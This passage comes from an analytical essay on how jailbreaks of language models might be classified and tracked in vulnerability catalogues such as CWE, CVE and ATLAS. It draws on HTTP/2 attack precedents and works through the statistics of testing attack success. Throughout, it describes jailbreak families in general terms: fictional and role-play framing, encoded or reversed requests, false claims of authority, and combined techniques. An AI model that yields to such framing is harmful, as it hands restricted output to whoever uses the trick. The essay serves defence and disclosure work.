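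The closest wording is in CIRCL's copy of CWE-1427, which lists training as one of the stages at which the weakness can arise if developers do not account for malicious inputs. That could be what went wrong with this model. But the wording describes how a product might acquire the weakness, and the definition still requires a product that mixes its instructions with outside data.

A hosted chatbot is different because the company runs software around the model. If that software returns the forbidden answer without checking it, CWE-1426 describes the missing check. If the encoded request fools an input filter, CWE-1039 may also apply, which covers machine learning systems that fail to handle inputs altered to cause misclassification. MITRE includes both in a collection, or "view", of AI-related weaknesses that it added in April 2026.

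These labels describe failures in the filters around the model, but still don't explain why the model complied. A company could correct both failures without making the model any better at refusing. This approach is close to NVIDIA's position that the application is responsible for containing the model. That is useful advice for application developers, but it is little help to a model developer who wants to compare the causes of different jailbreaks.

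In its notes on CWE-1426, MITRE acknowledges that AI weaknesses are poorly understood. Researchers have focused more on attacks, their effects and ways to prevent them than on root causes. MITRE also describes prompt injection as an attack that works against many weaknesses, and the same is probably true of jailbreaking. An entry called "jailbreak" would therefore not belong in CWE. Safety training that does not generalise to encoded text might be a better candidate, if researchers could establish that weakness as a cause.

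The latest version of CWE has features that would help classify jailbreaks. Entries can now refer to stages of AI development, such as training, when they explain where a weakness arises or how to detect it. They can also state that two weaknesses overlap. MITRE says such overlaps are uncommon in CWE, but they could be common among the causes of jailbreaks.

### Types and individual flaws

A type-level identifier lists no products, but someone studying prompt injection can use it to find records of related flaws in different products. By November 2026, 29 CVE records cited CWE-1427. One covers OpsTree REMS, where a logged-in user could get the chat assistant to reveal its hidden system prompt. Another covers DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source project with a flaw in the code that handles its memory files.

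The REMS flaw comes close to a jailbreak because the user is the attacker and obtains text the assistant is supposed to withhold. VulnCheck, the CNA that assigned its CVE number, scored it as a minor loss of confidentiality because the prompt revealed internal instructions.

The table compares the DeepSeek-Reasonix record with the two type-level entries.

| | AML.T0054 | CWE-1427 | CVE-2026-123653 |
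|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A method of attack | A kind of mistake | A flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix |
| Products affected | Generative and agentic AI in general | None listed as affected | Versions 2.0 to 2.52.0 |
| Remedy | General defences | General design advice | Upgrade to version 2.53.0 |
| Dates | When MITRE created and modified the entry | When people submitted and modified the entry | Published 6 November 2026 |

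An administrator who runs DeepSeek-Reasonix can act on the CVE record immediately. The CWE entry might help the project's programmers avoid similar mistakes, but the administrator could not tell from it that their installation was vulnerable. AML.T0054 would be even less help, because "Generative AI" includes practically every chatbot. The dates are also easy to misread, because a type's last-modified date shows when someone edited the page, not when an attack last worked.

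A type also lets people list defences once and apply them to many cases. For example, MITRE recommends that developers run a model without special privileges and use separate components to monitor its output. These measures could limit the damage from several jailbreak families, including undiscovered ones, but they are too general to show whether a chatbot resists any particular family.

D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, does not yet have a more detailed mapping. It links attacks to defences through the digital objects, or "artifacts", that both involve. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, the D3FEND page for AML.T0054, lists no artifacts and invites contributions. MITRE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists no related attacks or defences for CWE-1426. The identifiers make a shared mapping possible, but as with AVID's optional ATLAS labels, someone has to add the links.

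### Sorting by where the weakness arises

*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, by RAND researchers Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), proposes a framework that identifies 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI systems according to where and how each arises. The parts it covers range from the training data and tokenization (dividing text into the small units a model processes) to the model's internal layers and the interfaces people use.

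The RAND framework would classify jailbreaks by what they exploit, which is closer to CWE's approach than to ATLAS's. ATLAS would give an encoded request and a fictional scenario the same technique number, because both are ways of jailbreaking a model. An encoded request might succeed because the safety training included few examples of encoded text, or because a filter divides unusual text into units it does not recognise. The same request could therefore exploit weaknesses in different parts of the system.

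Knowing the difference would help a developer, since more varied training data might help with the first cause and a better filter with the second. However, an outside researcher testing a hosted chatbot may be unable to determine the location, because they see the prompt and the answer but usually not the training data, the filters or the reason they failed. They could report an ATLAS technique straight away but would have to guess the RAND class.

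The framework is better suited to explaining why jailbreaks persist. Alhajjar and colleagues find that many AI vulnerabilities are only partly patchable, because they result from the model's data, design and training goals. Such weaknesses can last through several versions of a model. The researchers recommend treating some as structural risks, which developers manage with monitoring, limits on what a system can do and other safeguards. A type-level record suits this approach because nobody expects to close it when one company releases an update.

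It would still need records of individual products. A structural weakness may affect every chatbot to some extent, but one may block a jailbreak almost every time while another fails on the first attempt. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend large-scale tests that account for this variation. They also call for clear criteria for classifying AI weaknesses and including them in existing vulnerability management systems. Their framework has 31 classes, so it offers more detail than ATLAS's single entry for jailbreaks, but the classes describe causes, and one jailbreak family may have several causes.

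## Where does one jailbreak family end and another begin?

A catalogue of jailbreak families needs a rule for deciding whether a newly reported jailbreak belongs to a family it already lists. ATLAS avoids the problem by putting all jailbreaks under a single entry, but a more detailed catalogue cannot. Two jailbreaks might count as the same family if they have similar wording, use the same idea, work through the same mechanism inside the model, or stop working after the same fix. Cataloguers could be most consistent if they grouped jailbreaks by idea, but recent taxonomies differ on where one idea ends and the next begins, and many jailbreaks combine several ideas.

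To compare the tests, suppose a developer trains a chatbot never to reveal how detective novels end, and four users get it to reveal one novel's ending anyway. One asks for a story in which a librarian tells a friend how the novel ends. Another asks for a play in which a barman tells a customer. A third spells the question backwards, and a fourth claims to be the novel's editor.

### Similar wording

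Comparing wording is quick, and two cataloguers with the same software would get the same result, but it would split one trick into many records. The librarian and barman requests might share hardly a word, and an Italian translation of either would share almost nothing with the original. *SoK* includes a dataset of 445,752 distinct jailbreak entries, each pairing a system prompt with a user prompt. Giving each entry its own record would produce more than nine times as many records as the CVE program published in 2025, although many of the entries probably reuse the same jailbreak with a different request.

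The test can also group prompts that should be separate. Asking for a scene in which the librarian reveals the ending differs by one word from asking for one in which she conceals it, but only the first request is a jailbreak.

Software can compare texts in subtler ways than counting shared words. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tried this on prompt injections, which attackers often build in the same ways as jailbreaks. They took 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks and removed the part of each that stated the attacker's goal. They then ran the templates through an encoder, a model that turns text into numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, and instructed it to represent how each attack was built. A clustering program sorted the results into 33 groups without using any labels.

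The groups matched the researchers' own labels moderately well, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Without the instruction, the same encoder scored 0.36. The researchers also sorted the templates into ten broader groups. Two templates with the same set of techniques fell in the same group 98% of the time if they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% of the time if they came from different ones. Random pairs did so 15% of the time. The ten groups evidently reflected each benchmark's writing style more than the techniques.

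A public catalogue would receive reports from many people with different writing habits, so the 0.3% figure is more relevant. Comparing text could still help identify near-copies of prompts already in the catalogue.

### The same idea

By this test, the librarian and the barman belong to the same family because both requests use fiction. The backwards question hides its meaning from the safeguards, and the false editor claims authority the user does not have. The four jailbreaks therefore belong to three families, whatever their wording or language.

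A jailbreak's family doesn't depend on what the user wants to know. Someone who used the librarian story to learn the murderer's name instead of the ending would be using the same jailbreak. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) classified jailbreaks separately by technique and by intended harm, because one technique can cause many harms and several techniques can cause the same harm. It described earlier classifications of techniques as often ad hoc, and sorted techniques by the level of language they exploit, from spelling up to the way context affects meaning.

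The weakness of the idea test is that an idea can be described at any level of detail. "Making a forbidden request look acceptable" would cover at least three of the four jailbreaks, while "a story about a librarian" would cover one. Whoever applies the test therefore has to choose a level of detail and write it down.

### The same internal mechanism

Two jailbreaks might also count as the same if they cause the same change inside the model. If researchers found that the librarian story and the false editor both weaken an internal signal that normally leads to a refusal, this test would put them in one family, even though a filter trained to recognise stories would miss the editor. The test could also put one jailbreak in two families, if the librarian story left that signal unchanged in another model and worked instead by keeping the model from detecting that the question is about an ending.

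Researchers study such mechanisms with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. Experiments on open-weight models suggest that probes predict well for the kinds of attack in their training data but poorly for other families. This is some evidence that families defined by their ideas also differ inside the model. But researchers need to group the attacks before they can test whether a probe trained on one group works on another, so probes are better for checking a set of families than for creating one.

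Outsiders cannot probe ChatGPT or Claude because they don't have access to the models' internals. Even with access, a result from one model might not hold for another. Damianakis and Psounis chose to study the text of attacks partly because each model has its own pattern of vulnerabilities, which depends more on its model family and training than on how capable it is.

### The same fix

For a defender, the most useful test of whether two jailbreaks belong to the same family may be whether one fix stops both. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute Google's position that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. They claim that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, a family could be defined as the set of jailbreaks that a defence blocks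 after being trained on a few of them. However, their essay argues for better reporting channels and includes no measurements of how broad a range of jailbreaks such a defence blocks.

The grouping also depends on which fix the developer chooses. The developer in the example could stop all four jailbreaks by making the chatbot refuse to discuss novels, which would put them in one family. A filter that blocked the word "librarian" would stop the story about the librarian but not the one about the barman, which would put two nearly identical jailbreaks in different families. Two companies that chose different fixes could disagree about the families without either being wrong. A cataloguer also needs to file a jailbreak when the report arrives, which may be long before anyone has a fix.

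Benchmarks could eventually supply better evidence. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, for MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They sent each model 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with jailbreak techniques. Across all models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the jailbreaks. But three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests.

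These models may have recognised the signs of a jailbreak and refused regardless of what the prompt asked for, though Maple and colleagues also mention other explanations, such as models failing to understand the rewritten requests. Knowing which techniques the models recognised would be useful, since a defence that stopped some categories and missed others would show where the fix test puts the boundaries between families. However, the researchers withhold each model's results by attack category, partly because they cannot yet give reliable margins of error.

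### How three taxonomies draw the lines

The taxonomy behind this benchmark comes from an earlier stage of the project, version 0.7. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, classify prompts by "mechanism", but they mean what the attacker does to the prompt, not what happens inside the model. They have four families:

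- Perturbation changes the wording or spelling of a request but keeps its meaning;
- Encoding Abuse hides the request in a code or an unusual format;
- Overt Carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules or adopt a persona;
- Composition & Ordering relies on how the parts of the prompt fit together.

The researchers divided the benchmark's jailbreak prompts into eight categories and seventeen narrower types. Each prompt must go into exactly one type, according to its dominant technique, because counting a prompt twice would distort the benchmark's statistics. The researchers drafted the families from existing knowledge, sorted published attacks into them, and revised the boundaries until each attack fit in only one place. This shows that they could sort their own collection, but not that two outsiders would classify a new jailbreak the same way.

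*Guarding the Guardrails* sorts jailbreak techniques into seven families and allows more than one label per conversation. For this taxonomy, 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The researchers labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand and recorded combinations of techniques. Impersonation Attacks & Fictional Scenarios was by far the most common family, with 696 conversations (51.0%). Because this family covers half the collection, its label does little to distinguish one conversation from another, so a catalogue would also need the taxonomy's second level, which separates role-play from fiction.

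*SoK* first separates black-box attacks from white-box attacks, which need access to the model's internals, and then divides both by method. It also breaks attacks down into "atomic" tactics, which can overlap and combine.

The table shows where each scheme would put the librarian story. It includes the prompt injection taxonomy by Damianakis and Psounis, which has a clear place for fiction.

| Scheme | Main groups | Basis of division | Labels per attack | Fictional framing |
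|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues, version 0.7 | Four families | What the attacker does to the prompt | One | Apparently Composition & Ordering, apart from role-play |
| *Guarding the Guardrails* | Seven families | How the prompt gets past the safeguards | Several allowed | Same family as role-play |
| *SoK* | Two threat models, then methods | The attacker's access, then the technique | Tactics may overlap | Probably black-box, under prompt modification |
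| Damianakis and Psounis | Six classes | Which part of the text the attacker changes | Several allowed | Scenario Framing, with personas |

Small changes to the story would move the jailbreak to a different family in some schemes but not in others. If the user asked the chatbot to play the librarian, *Guarding the Guardrails* would keep the jailbreak in the same family, but the MLCommons taxonomy would probably move it to Overt Carriers, which includes persona prompts. If the user dropped the story and claimed to need the ending for academic research, *Guarding the Guardrails* would still keep it in the same family, but Damianakis and Psounis would move it to Social Engineering because the user is giving a real-world reason. *JailBound* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark, puts fictional, educational, role-play and administrative scenarios in a single type.

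A catalogue number for "fictional framing" would therefore mean little unless the catalogue also published a definition of the term. The disagreement extends well beyond these schemes. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 taxonomies and sets of labels, with 1,488 categories in total, and found that 709 of the categories described something other than how an attack's text was built, such as the attacker's goal, the route by which the text reached the model, or the method used to find a working prompt.

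How a prompt was found is easy to confuse with the idea behind it. A program that tries thousands of prompts might produce a librarian story much like the one a person wrote. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which turns published attacks into working code for benchmarks, separates the two by giving each attack one label for how the attacker searches for prompts and another for how the prompt disguises its intent. A catalogue needs only the second label to decide which family a jailbreak belongs to.

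### Would two cataloguers agree?

The proper way to answer this would be to give two people the same jailbreaks and definitions and count how often they choose the same family. None of the three jailbreak taxonomies seems to include this figure. Maple and colleagues mention higher-than-expected agreement among human raters in version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, but those raters judged whether the models' responses were unsafe, not which technique the prompts used.

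The closest available measurement is for prompt injections. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 8,663 attacks and quote the words that justified each label. The first author then labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels scored 0.97 for the six broad classes and 0.92 for the 34 narrower techniques, on a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary labels and gives 1 for a perfect match. When the model labelled a separate sample of 64 attacks twice, its two sets of labels scored 0.99 for classes and 0.97 for techniques.

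These scores are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well people new to the definitions would do. The human labeller had helped to write them. Almost every attack also belongs to the broadest class, which covers any manipulation of the instruction, including a plain command, so that label is hard to get wrong. The lower score for techniques is more relevant to jailbreak families, which are mostly narrower than the six classes.

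The scheme's written rules for difficult cases probably helped. Labellers first decode any hidden text so they can read the whole attack, then check for the other classes in a fixed order. A persona that the attacker gives the model counts as Scenario Framing, while a claim about the attacker's own identity counts as Social Engineering. By these rules, the false editor belongs under Social Engineering and a chatbot that plays an editor belongs under Scenario Framing, and even cataloguers who disagree with that boundary could apply it in the same way.

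### Combinations

If a user asks for the librarian story and spells the whole request backwards, the jailbreak uses both fiction and obfuscation. The taxonomies treat such combinations differently. Under the MLCommons rule, a labeller would have to decide which technique dominates. If neither did, the prompt would fall outside the taxonomy, which leaves such mixtures for future versions. Benchmark designers can leave out awkward cases because they choose what to test, but a catalogue needs a way to handle every valid report.

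*JailBound* gives hybrid attacks their own type. This gives each one a place, but it groups the backwards librarian story with every other mixture, including some that share neither of its techniques. *Guarding the Guardrails* allows the story to have both labels, which keeps more information.

A catalogue could instead give each combination its own number, but the list would grow quickly. With 20 techniques, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Adding the 20 single techniques gives 1,350 entries. If order also mattered, there would be 7,240.

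Most of those entries might stay empty. The 34 techniques in the prompt injection taxonomy allow 6,579 combinations of up to three, but the 4,663 benchmark templates contained only 631 distinct sets of labels. That is still far more than 34, and many of the 631 would differ only slightly from each other.

Jailbreaks that combine techniques are too common to treat as exceptions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that combining simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many kinds of harmful request) in two of four leading models. Counting each one as a new family would make the problem look larger without showing defenders which techniques the jailbreaks share.

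Benchmarks may also understate how often attackers combine techniques. Damianakis and Psounis labelled a sample of 4,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. Adding up the share of attacks in each class gives an average of about 3.3 classes per attack, compared with 1.9 for the benchmark templates. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of the competition attacks but only 5% of the templates. These were prompt injections against one kind of product, so the figures for jailbreaks could be quite different. But if people who attack chatbots adapt similarly, a rule of one family per jailbreak would suit laboratory examples better than real reports.

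### A rule that cataloguers could apply

The most practical rule is to give each component idea one number and let a report cite as many numbers as it needs. The 20 techniques would then need 20 numbers, and a report on the backwards librarian story would cite the numbers for fiction and obfuscation, so a search for either would find it. The catalogue would also need to define each idea, with examples of what it includes and excludes, because the taxonomies show that a name such as "role-play" is not enough.

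The other tests are still useful. Similar wording can alert a cataloguer to a possible duplicate. Cataloguers can add evidence about a model's internals or a successful fix to the record when it becomes available, and this evidence could eventually justify splitting or merging families. But it should not determine which family a new report is assigned to, because few people who report a jailbreak will have it.

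Checking whether techniques share a fix is particularly useful for deciding when to create a new family. Damianakis and Psounis add a class to their taxonomy only if it works in a way that no existing class covers and does not fit within one as a technique. It must also recur in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and a different kind of defence must target it. A jailbreak catalogue could adopt similar conditions so that a new nickname would not automatically create a new family. It would also need a provisional category for new ideas, since waiting for three sources could delay a warning.

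This rule would give separate numbers to the ideas behind the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's note VU#667211. Inception, which uses nested scenarios, would count as fiction. So would a single-layer role-play, whose record might also cite a number for personas. The extra layer would be a detail in Inception's description unless researchers found that it needed a different defence.

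## How can one record cover many models and changing versions?

An identifier for a technique such as fiction or encoding describes the idea behind a jailbreak, but customers also want to know whether it works on the chatbot they use. One record can list many products, as some CVE records already do. Deciding what to write beside each product is harder, because a jailbreak may succeed on one attempt in fifty, on last month's version of a model but not this month's, or only where no filter is running. An "affected" status therefore means little unless the record also gives the version, the date and the test used.

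### How the CVE Program counts flaws

The CVE Program's current rules count flaws mainly by whether they are "Independently Fixable", which roughly means that someone could fix one without fixing the other. Independently fixable flaws should have separate CVE IDs, while conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination should share one.

Products that contain the same faulty code share a CVE ID, as with Heartbleed, and other products should have their own. Products can also be vulnerable because they follow the same specification or use another product's functionality. Each vulnerable implementation must then have its own CVE ID, unless there is no secure way to follow the specification or use the functionality, in which case a single CVE ID must cover them all. Under an earlier version of the rules, Spring and colleagues used similar reasoning to conclude that gradient descent would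 need only one CVE ID.

The record lists the versions of a product that have the flaw, and those versions do not get their own numbers. A CNA must not assign a second number just because the same flaw exists in a version that the supplier no longer supports.

The rules for doubtful cases can leave a CNA with one record per chatbot, each covering several families of jailbreak, instead of one record per family. Suppose a CNA receives two jailbreaks of one chatbot, a role-play and an encoded request, and cannot tell whether the developer could fix one without the other. It should give them a single CVE ID. If it then learns that the role-play also works on a competitor's chatbot, and cannot tell whether the two products share vulnerable code, it should assign the products different CVE IDs.

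Under the rules, each CNA uses its own judgement to interpret "Independently Fixable", and a CNA that changes its mind can split one assignment into several or merge several into one.

### Two attacks on web servers

HTTP/2 is a protocol that browsers and web servers use to exchange pages. In 2023 and 2024 researchers disclosed two ways to overload servers that use it. The first attack got one CVE ID shared across products, while the second got a separate ID for almost every product.

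The first is Rapid Reset. One HTTP/2 connection can carry many requests at once, each in its own "stream", and servers limit how many streams a client may have open. A post on the security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2023) explains how attackers got around the limit by rapidly opening streams and cancelling each one immediately. The server has to set up and tear down every stream, but few are open at any moment, so the client never reaches the limit. According to the post, CVE-2023-44487 "was issued to track this issue across implementations".

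GCVE (2023), a public vulnerability database, has a copy of the record. The record's description attributes the vulnerability to the protocol itself, and MITRE, the CNA that assigned the number, entered "n/a" for the vendor, product and version. Since then, CISA has listed the affected product as HTTP version 2.0 and the vendor as the IETF, which publishes the standard. Siemens has added its own industrial products, with version numbers.

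The record's list of products is nearly empty, but the shared number is still useful because the record has well over a hundred links to advisories, patches and discussions from different projects. Some of the most useful information is only in those links. Two of them, about HAProxy and a library called hyper, have web addresses indicating that the software is not affected. A program that read only the status fields would miss both.

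The current rules require a record to identify a product, so MITRE's "n/a" entries would be harder to justify under them. The rules do not apply to older records.

The second attack is the CONTINUATION flood. An HTTP/2 request begins with a list of headers, such as the address of the page and the type of browser. A client can split a long list into several pieces, called CONTINUATION frames, and mark the last one with a flag. An attacker never sends the flag, so a vulnerable server keeps reading until it runs out of memory or processing power.

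On 3 April 2024 the coordinators at CERT/CC covered this attack in a single note, VU#421644, but the CVE IDs went to individual products. CERT/CC's *HTTP/2 CONTINUATION frames can be utilized for DoS attacks* lists ten of them and describes nine. One number would have been a poor fit because the products failed in different ways. The library amphp/http collected the pieces without checking their total size until the flag arrived. Go, a programming language with its own HTTP/2 code, read and discarded any number of them, which wasted processing time. Tempesta, a firewall, had rate limits that were off by default and were either too high to catch the attack or too low for normal requests. Envoy, a program that relays web traffic, got two numbers, one for running out of memory and one for exhausting the processor.

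Bartek Nowotarski, who reported the flood, told The Hacker News (*HTTP/2 Vulnerability*, 2024) that the protocol's specification mentions several security problems with CONTINUATION frames but not the case where the final flag never arrives. Programmers could still follow the specification safely by setting a limit. This fits the rule that each implementation gets its own number when the specification can be implemented securely.

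Separate CVE numbers make it hard to track the whole attack. The Hacker News article lists CVE-2024-24549, for the web server Apache Tomcat, but CERT/CC's note does not. Someone who relied on the note alone would not have known to look for it.

### Neither precedent is tidy

Go's developers gave their version of the Rapid Reset flaw a separate ID, CVE-2023-39325, and listed the shared ID as related. They fixed it by making the server close a connection whose queue of requests grows too large. This required no change to the protocol, so a CNA that applied today's rule strictly might have decided that the protocol could be implemented securely and that every implementation needed its own ID.

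In MadeYouReset, a third HTTP/2 attack, the attacker gets the server to cancel the streams. Its records mixed the two approaches from the start. CERT/CC tracks the attack as CVE-2025-8671 but notes that some vendors assigned numbers to their own products, such as CVE-2025-48989 for Apache Tomcat. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-8671* describes the flaw as a common weakness in implementations and "not a protocol bug". It uses the shared number for any additional modules that may be vulnerable and refers readers to the product-specific numbers for details.

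| | Rapid Reset | CONTINUATION flood | MadeYouReset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE ID for the whole attack | CVE-2023-44487 | None | CVE-2025-8671 |
| CVE IDs for single products | At least one, for Go | At least eleven | Several |
| Where the fault lies | The protocol, according to the CVE record | The implementations | A mismatch between the protocol and how servers work |

### Which precedent fits a jailbreak family?

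Competing developers train their models in similar ways, but the models share no code. OpenAI can retrain a model or change a filter without affecting Claude, so a role-play jailbreak that works on both looks like two flaws that can be fixed separately. If so, a jailbreak family resembles the CONTINUATION flood, and each vendor's products would need their own number.

Models derived from the same open-weight model are a partial exception. Training a model a little further leaves most of its behaviour unchanged. The rules mention shared "code", not weights, but weights are the closest equivalent, so a CNA could reasonably use one number to cover such models.

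A CNA could also assign a single number under the rule on specifications if it treated common training methods as something like a specification. It would then have to decide whether developers can use those methods securely. Some evidence suggests they can, at least against strong attacks of one kind. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tests leading models for "universal" jailbreaks, which it defines as those with an attack success rate above 75% in at least one area of misuse. It found none for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or the most recent Claude and GPT models, although two other models were susceptible. If some developers can resist a family of jailbreaks and others cannot, the fault seems to lie more in implementation than in the methods.

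There is also evidence on the other side. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied why a jailbreak found on one model sometimes works on another. They concluded that jailbreaks do not succeed merely because safety training fails to cover unusual inputs. Their results suggest "a more fundamental flaw" in how models represent text in context. A flaw that many models have for the same reason would be closer to Rapid Reset.

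Read strictly, the CVE rules probably favour separate numbers, because a CNA should assign different ones when it is unsure about either shared code or a secure specification. But separate numbers would not help someone who has heard of a new family and wants to find every affected product. For that person, MadeYouReset is the most useful precedent, because it has one number for the whole attack and further numbers for products whose makers want to describe their own flaw and fix.

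Under the CVE rules, a CNA may use a record's description and references to explain how that record relates to other CVE IDs. The rules discourage identifiers from other schemes in the description unless they are necessary, but allow them in the references. A vendor's CVE record could therefore list a family number from another catalogue in its references.

### Ninety-six combinations

If eight vendors each offer three models, and each model has had four versions, a jailbreak might work on any of 8 × 3 × 4 = 96 versions. A catalogue could divide these versions among its records in several ways.

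| One record for each | Number of records | Status entries per record |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 1 | 96 |
| Vendor | 8 | 12 |
| Model | 24 | 4 |
| Version | 96 | 1 |

A single record avoids repetition, although it doesn't reduce testing, because every row still requires 96 decisions about status. If researchers find a better description of the jailbreak, the catalogue's staff can correct it once, and anyone who cites the record's number refers to the same text. With 96 records, the descriptions could easily end up different, and a reader would have to find them all to learn how widely the jailbreak works.

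The difference grows with the number of families. A catalogue of 20 families would have 20 records if each family had one, or 1,920 if each family had a separate record for every model version. If every model then received an update, the first catalogue would need 480 new entries in its existing records, while the second would need 480 new records.

Ordinary CVE records keep such lists short by using version ranges. In the Rapid Reset record, for example, Siemens uses one entry to list all versions of its SINEC NMS product before 3.0 as affected. Ranges could reduce the 96 entries to 24, or one per model, but only if a fix in one version carries over to the next. If versions 1 and 3 of a model were vulnerable and versions 2 and 4 were not, no single range could cover only the vulnerable versions.

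Someone also has to keep the entries up to date. CNAs should update a CVE record when important information changes, such as when a fix becomes available, but they may weigh the effort against the value of the update. A CNA maintaining one record with 96 entries from eight vendors would depend on those vendors for much of its information.

The CVE Program now lets a supplier add its own section to an existing record, stating how a flaw in someone else's software affects its products. The program's Board minutes describe a pilot open only to suppliers that are CVE Numbering Authorities, limited at first to three to five participants because of concerns about scaling. They describe two technical approaches, one that adds the supplier's full information to the record and another that adds only a reference to it. According to Siemens' security news page *Missing Authentication Vulnerability in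 Node-RED on SIMATIC IoT2050 with Industrial OS*, the program introduced the scheme in April 2026. Siemens last updated its part of the Rapid Reset record on 12 May 2026, more than two and a half years after the record first appeared.

The mechanism is for flaws in an "upstream dependency", a component that a supplier gets from elsewhere. It fits a shop assistant built on another company's model quite well, but not the eight vendors in the example, because none of them gets its model from another. The technical format would still work for them, since it already lets several organisations publish different statuses in one record.

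### When every attempt fails

A CVE record can list a product as affected, unaffected or unknown. These terms were fairly clear for Heartbleed, because the faulty code was either in the product or not. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same jailbreak can fail on one attempt and work on the next without any change to the model.

Suppose a jailbreak has a true attack success rate of 2%, and a tester tries it 50 times. Each attempt fails with probability 0.98. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all 50 fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

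0.98^50 ≈ 0.364

The tester would therefore see no successes about 36% of the time, and might wrongly report that the model was unaffected.

To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the tester needs enough attempts, *n*, to bring the probability of total failure down to 5%:

0.98^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

so the tester needs 149 attempts. For all 96 combinations, that comes to 14,304 attempts for one jailbreak.

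If all *n* attempts fail, reversing the calculation gives the highest success rate that is still plausible, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). At that rate, all *n* attempts would fail only 5% of the time.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Chance of this if the true rate is 2% | Highest plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 63% |
| 50 | 36% | 5.8% |
| 127 | 7.7% | 2.3% |
| 149 | 4.9% | 2.0% |

The rows for 3 and 127 attempts match the persona detector's results in AVID's two reports on gpt-oss-20b. A jailbreak that works more often than it fails could still fail three times in a row. A run of 127 failures is much stronger evidence that it rarely works, though no number of failures can show that its true success rate is zero.

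One genuine success is enough to show that a jailbreak can work on a model, but a tester who reports "unaffected" can only mean that the success rate is probably below some figure. Readers cannot work out that figure unless the record includes the number of attempts.

### Attempts that are not independent

The figures of 36% and 149 assume that attempts are independent, which may not be true in real tests. Suppose a jailbreak always works for one question in a set of 50 and never works for the other 49. Its average success rate is still 2%, but a tester who kept repeating one of the 49 would never succeed, while a tester who tried all 50 once would find the one that works. Testers who report "50 attempts" should therefore state whether they asked 50 different questions or one question 50 times.

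The tester's skill also matters. *AI Security Leaderboard* compared a random search for combinations of jailbreak techniques with an expert-guided search. On both susceptible models, the expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A status based only on random search would have made these models look considerably safer than they were.

A test can also report a success that didn't happen. *JailMeter* (2026), a framework for judging whether jailbreaks succeed, points out that a model may appear to comply but never provide what the user asked for. A careless detector would count that reply as a success. If a detector made this mistake in 2% of cases, a test of 149 attempts on a model that never truly complied would report at least one success about 95% of the time. A person should read the answer before a single reported success changes a product's status to "affected".

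### Which version, and which filter?

Even a well-designed test applies only to the system tested. Anyone can identify a downloaded model by its file, but a company can change the model behind a hosted chatbot without publishing a new version number. AVID's single entry for GPT-4o covers several releases under the same name, and CERT/CC's note on Time Bandit does not include the version in which OpenAI's mitigation took effect.

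The CVE rules let a CNA identify a vulnerable product by date as well as by version number, so a record could state that a jailbreak worked on a hosted chatbot on 3 March. That statement would be accurate and easy to check against the company's announcements. But a reader in June could not tell from it whether the chatbot had changed since, and after enough unannounced updates the correct status would be "unknown".

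Under the CVE rules, "unknown" is usually a temporary status. CNAs should replace it with "affected" or "unaffected" within a reasonable time, although it may remain permanently if, for example, someone suspects that a product is affected but nobody has investigated. A hosted model's status could instead change from "affected" to "unknown" because the evidence has become too old.

Whether a jailbreak works can also depend on a filter outside the model. Suppose a company filters a model's answers in its chat app but offers the same model to programmers without the filter. A jailbreak that gets the model to comply might fail in the app and succeed for the programmers, so a record that listed only the model's name could be right about one service and wrong about the other. If every model in the example were available both ways, the 96 combinations would become 192.

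Filters also change independently of the model. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) studied jailbreak detectors using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. Its researchers argue that a detector has to keep performing well as users invent new jailbreaks and share the ones that work. Because human labelling is expensive, they propose a detector that labels new examples itself and retrains on them. A company that used one would be changing its chatbot's defences continually while the model stayed the same. The jailbreaks in circulation have certainly changed since 2023, but a tester who records only the model version still leaves out part of what produced the result.

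Hosted and downloadable products also need different responses. A CNA must not use the CVE tag for hosted services if the flaw also affects a product that customers run themselves. So a single record for both ChatGPT and an open-weight model would have to omit the tag, and customers would need to check the individual entries to see whether they had anything to install.

### What "fixed" could mean

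When a supplier says that it has fixed an ordinary bug, it usually means that a certain version no longer contains the faulty code. A company that says it has fixed a jailbreak could mean any of the following:

- the exact prompts in the report no longer work;
- other prompts from the same family do not work either;
- the model still complies, but a filter blocks the answer;
- the jailbreak works much less often than before.

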